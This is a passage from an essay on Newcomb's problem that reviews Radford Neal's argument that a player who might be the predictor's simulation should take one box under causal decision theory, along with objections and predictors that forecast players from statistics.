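Lewis came close to this argument in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and see what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such copies without noticing that the player might be one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends one-boxing in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). He imagines a player who starts thinking about a childhood summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" (a patronizing counselor) and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast this, a predictor would have to know about the camp and follow the player's train of thought. Aaronson concludes that forecasting the choice is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably can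 predict everything else about you. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior, so such a predictor must contain another copy of you.

A reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast the choice of boxes, which might involve a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling you liked, but another reader doubted that people can do this. The critics seem right about most players. For example, someone who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years is easy to predict from that fact alone. The first reader also pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a player knew and accepted it. It could then fill the opaque box for nearly every player without simulating anyone, and players would do better to take both boxes.

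Another reader suggested that your free will consists in choosing which circuit to run, and that you then have to hand the circuit to the predictor. Aaronson liked this way of putting it, but the suggestion resembles Casper's later proposal, and neither helps someone who is already deliberating. The simulation argument does apply to that person, who may be a simulation running before the predictor has filled the boxes.

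### The calculation

Neal had made the same argument in 2006, and his 2026 paper works it out in more detail. Suppose that you want the real player to end up with as much money as possible, whether you are that player or the simulation. The real player then receives:

| Who you are | The other copy takes | If you take one box | If you take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real player | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
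| The real player | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| The simulation | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The simulation | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is $1,000 better if you are the real player, but $1,000,000 worse if you are the simulation. Let q be your probability of being the simulation, and treat the other copy's choice as fixed, as CDT does. Then:

advantage of one-boxing = q × 1,000,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000

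One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever q, the probability that you are the simulation, exceeds 1/1001, or about 0.1%. With one simulation and no clue to which copy you are, q is one half and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $499,500 higher. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

If you let the other copy's choice vary with yours, as EDT does, one-boxing's advantage when q is one half becomes 999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. So the case for one-boxing doesn't depend on treating the other choice as fixed. For an accurate predictor, EDT's figure is about twice CDT's because, as Neal explains, there are two of you and CDT counts only what one of them brings about.

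The argument depends more on the assumption that, if you were the simulation, you would care about the real player's money. If you wouldn't, you can ignore the possibility that you are the simulation, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real player's and it never knows that it isn't the real player. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, he argues, so someone who didn't care about a near-copy would have no reason to care about their own future self. That goes too far, because many people think their future self matters to them because it will grow out of their present self, and the real player doesn't grow out of the simulation. But the argument requires the simulation to care only slightly about the real player's money. With q at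 one half, one-boxing is the better choice if the simulation values a dollar for the real player at more than a tenth of a cent.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run three of them and go by the majority. Neal supposes that every copy, real or simulated, takes one box with the same probability p, using a random method that can give different copies different results. The real player's expected winnings are then

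1,000,000 × (3p²(1 − p) + p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

where the first bracket is the probability that at least two of the three simulations take one box. The total is highest when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. It comes to $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always one-boxing. Randomizing helps because one stray two-boxer among the three simulations doesn't change the majority, while a real player who strays usually gets an extra $1,000.

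The copies can reach the same answer from inside. You have a one in four chance of being the real player. If you are one of the simulations, your choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So:

advantage of one-boxing = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000

This is zero when p is 0.99983, so no copy regrets acting as the random method dictates. Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real and simulated players are one person who necessarily makes one choice. The result does show that they do better if their acts can differ. But a defender of FDT can reply that they still share a decision procedure, which includes the randomizing.

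The same formula allows a much worse result. If you are sure that the other copies will take both boxes, then p is 0, the other two simulations never disagree, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. If every copy reasons this way, the real player leaves with $1,000. Someone who set p for all the copies at once would never choose 0. With several simulations, then, a follower of CDT who is unsure who they are may still take both boxes, depending on what they expect the other copies to do.

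### Whether you could be the simulation

Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction, say 99.99%, would require a simulation, because a choice can depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. He concedes that nobody can build such a simulation now. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would be good enough. If the player were a program on a digital computer, the predictor could copy it exactly, but Neal treats that as a different problem from the one with a human player.

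Neal also admits that a simulation may break the rules of Newcomb's problem. The player is supposed to know that the box has already been filled, and someone who may be the simulation doesn't know this. Neal says that if this disqualifies the case, no genuine Newcomb problem has a near-perfect predictor. If it doesn't, the player should take one box. CDT gives the right answer either way, but a one-boxer may feel that Neal has replaced the problem with a different one. His argument gives no reason to leave the $1,000 once the contents are settled, and a player who learned that they were real should take both boxes.

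In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked the argument in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, after hearing it from many defenders of FDT. The post makes two objections:

- We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. I am conscious, so I know that I'm not the simulation.
- Decision theory generally assumes that people are self-interested. If I were the simulation, I would care about myself and not about the person outside.

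Neal's paper assumes functionalism, the view that anything with the right pattern of mental processing is conscious, which implies that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. He accepts that someone who believes in unconscious simulations, and knows that they aren't one, should treat the predictor like one that uses statistics, which in his view means taking both boxes. Neal and that person therefore disagree about consciousness more than about decisions.

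A reader replied that if you could tell yourself apart from the simulation by being conscious, the difference would affect your decisions and the simulation would predict you badly. This doesn't follow if an unconscious process can go through the same steps and also print "I am conscious". But then the simulation also produces the line "I am conscious, so I'm not the simulation", and the real player needs some further reason to trust it. The stipulation provides one. Without it, a player would have to be more than 99.9% sure of not being the simulation for two-boxing to be better. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that simulations are conscious, and that if they are, you are equally likely to be either copy. Then q, the probability that you are the simulation, is 0.005, and one-boxing is still better by $4,005.

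On self-interest, the same reader said they would want the version of themselves outside the simulation to be happy too. CDT and EDT work with whatever goals an agent has, so the objection succeeds only against players who are too selfish to care about that other version. The usual description of Newcomb's problem specifies that the player wants money, but not who a copy should want to get it.

The argument also doesn't support everything that FDT's defenders want it to. In MacAskill's bomb case, the predictor used a simulation. If you are that simulation, taking the Left box could save the real player $100, but if you are the real player, it will burn you to death. With q at one half, CDT recommends paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. Some defenders of FDT say that by taking Left you save nearly a trillion trillion other versions of yourself from paying the $100. *reframing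 lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that we have no reason to think these others exist, and that the story mentions only one simulation.

The argument has more effect in another case, from Bentham's Bulldog. A predictor puts everyone to sleep, simulates you, and wakes you only if it forecasts that thirty years later you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. The blogger calls it crazy to cut off the leg, because by then you know that you are awake. But a faithful simulation would also think it knew that. If you can't rule out being the simulation, and you care about the real sleeper, then under CDT you should cut off the leg whenever q times the value of waking exceeds the harm of cutting it off, where q is the probability that you are the simulation.

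The post also objects that FDT hasn't solved the problem of approximate copies, and concludes that FDT doesn't determine what to do unless the simulation is exact. Neal's calculation avoids this problem because it uses CDT, which needs only the probability that you are the simulation.

### Predicting people from statistics

Many predictors wouldn't simulate anyone, so q would be zero. Neal describes one that somebody with ample money and few scruples could build today:

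1. Sort people into categories using ordinary facts. Whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cm³ gives 16 categories.
2. Tell a sample of people from each category that they face a predictor with accuracy R, and count how many take one box. Nobody has achieved that accuracy yet, so this step may require bribing witnesses. Asking people what they would do isn't reliable enough.
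3. Work out whether the counts allow accuracy R. If they don't, try again with new people and a lower R.
4. Once the two agree, tell later players the accuracy, which is now true, and fill their boxes according to their categories.

The predictor makes some of its forecasts at random, so that it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal illustrates what is possible with invented populations:

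| Categories' shares of the population | One-boxers in each category | Highest equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 5%, 55% | 77.0% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 80%, 10%, 70% | 70.7% |
| 10%, 90% | 40%, 0% | 94.1% |

All of these are far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree. Evidence from real people is more limited. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, and the stakes were about a dollar. Looking back at the answers, they found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

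Players must also believe that the accuracy applies to them. Neal calculates that if a predictor is right 70% of the time, a player who doesn't know their category, or knows nothing that distinguishes it from the others, should give its forecast a 70% chance of being right. In one example, a player who knows they belong to a category containing a fifth of the population should give it 63%. Private knowledge is the biggest threat to this belief, since someone with an unusual upbringing or a clever new argument may think the statistics don't apply to them. The predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret. Neal claims only that the scheme is easy to imagine without magic or future technology, not that anyone will ever run it.

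### Why Neal would take both boxes

Against this predictor, one-boxers still end up richer on average. Neal's first invented population shows why. To reach 77%, the predictor fills the box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. Average winnings work out as follows:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
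| Smaller category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them are in the category with the full boxes, and taking one box doesn't put anyone in that category.

Neal supports this with an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves every box empty. Players know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first think these equally likely. A player who considers themselves typical and takes one box should then be 80% confident that most people do the same:

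(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But every opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The "Why aren't you rich?" objection to two-boxing fails here, even though each two-boxer expected to be poor.

This is a good argument against relying on EDT's calculation alone. It is weaker against one-boxers who rely on average winnings, because the impersonal version removes the difference in winnings. Neal answers that the causes are of the same kind in both versions. Upbringing, reading, genes and much else influence both your choice and the choices of the people the predictor studied. He thinks that if you knew exactly how these influences worked, you would take both boxes whatever they were, so you should also take both when you don't know.

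The philosopher John Pollock argued similarly about a predictor who reads a single gene. You would take both boxes whichever variant a test revealed, so you may as well take them without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem. Your choice is evidence of what is in the box only before the test, so different acts can be rational before and after it. Neal answers with the case of a lesion that causes cancer and also makes people adopt a decision rule that tells them to smoke. Everyone in this case wants to smoke, so noticing the desire tells you nothing about whether you have the lesion, and the tickle defense doesn't help. EDT seems to recommend paying a small sum to find out whether you have the lesion and then smoking whatever the result. Neal calls this clearly irrational, since you could smoke and keep the money.

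He adds an election in which voters have only selfish motives. You are tolerant and conscientious and support the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. If your voting is a sign that other conscientious people will vote, then under EDT that is a reason against voting for your own candidate. Staying at home may also be the right choice under CDT, but only because voting takes time and one vote is unlikely to change the result.

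These cases are aimed at EDT, and a defender of FDT can accept most of what Neal says about them. FDT also recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses height and place of birth, as it does with eye color. Neal and FDT's defenders often agree about what to do, whether the predictor simulates the player or uses only such facts. They disagree when the predictor works out where the player's reasoning will lead without creating a simulated person the player could be. FDT recommends taking one box in that case, while Neal's CDT recommends taking both.
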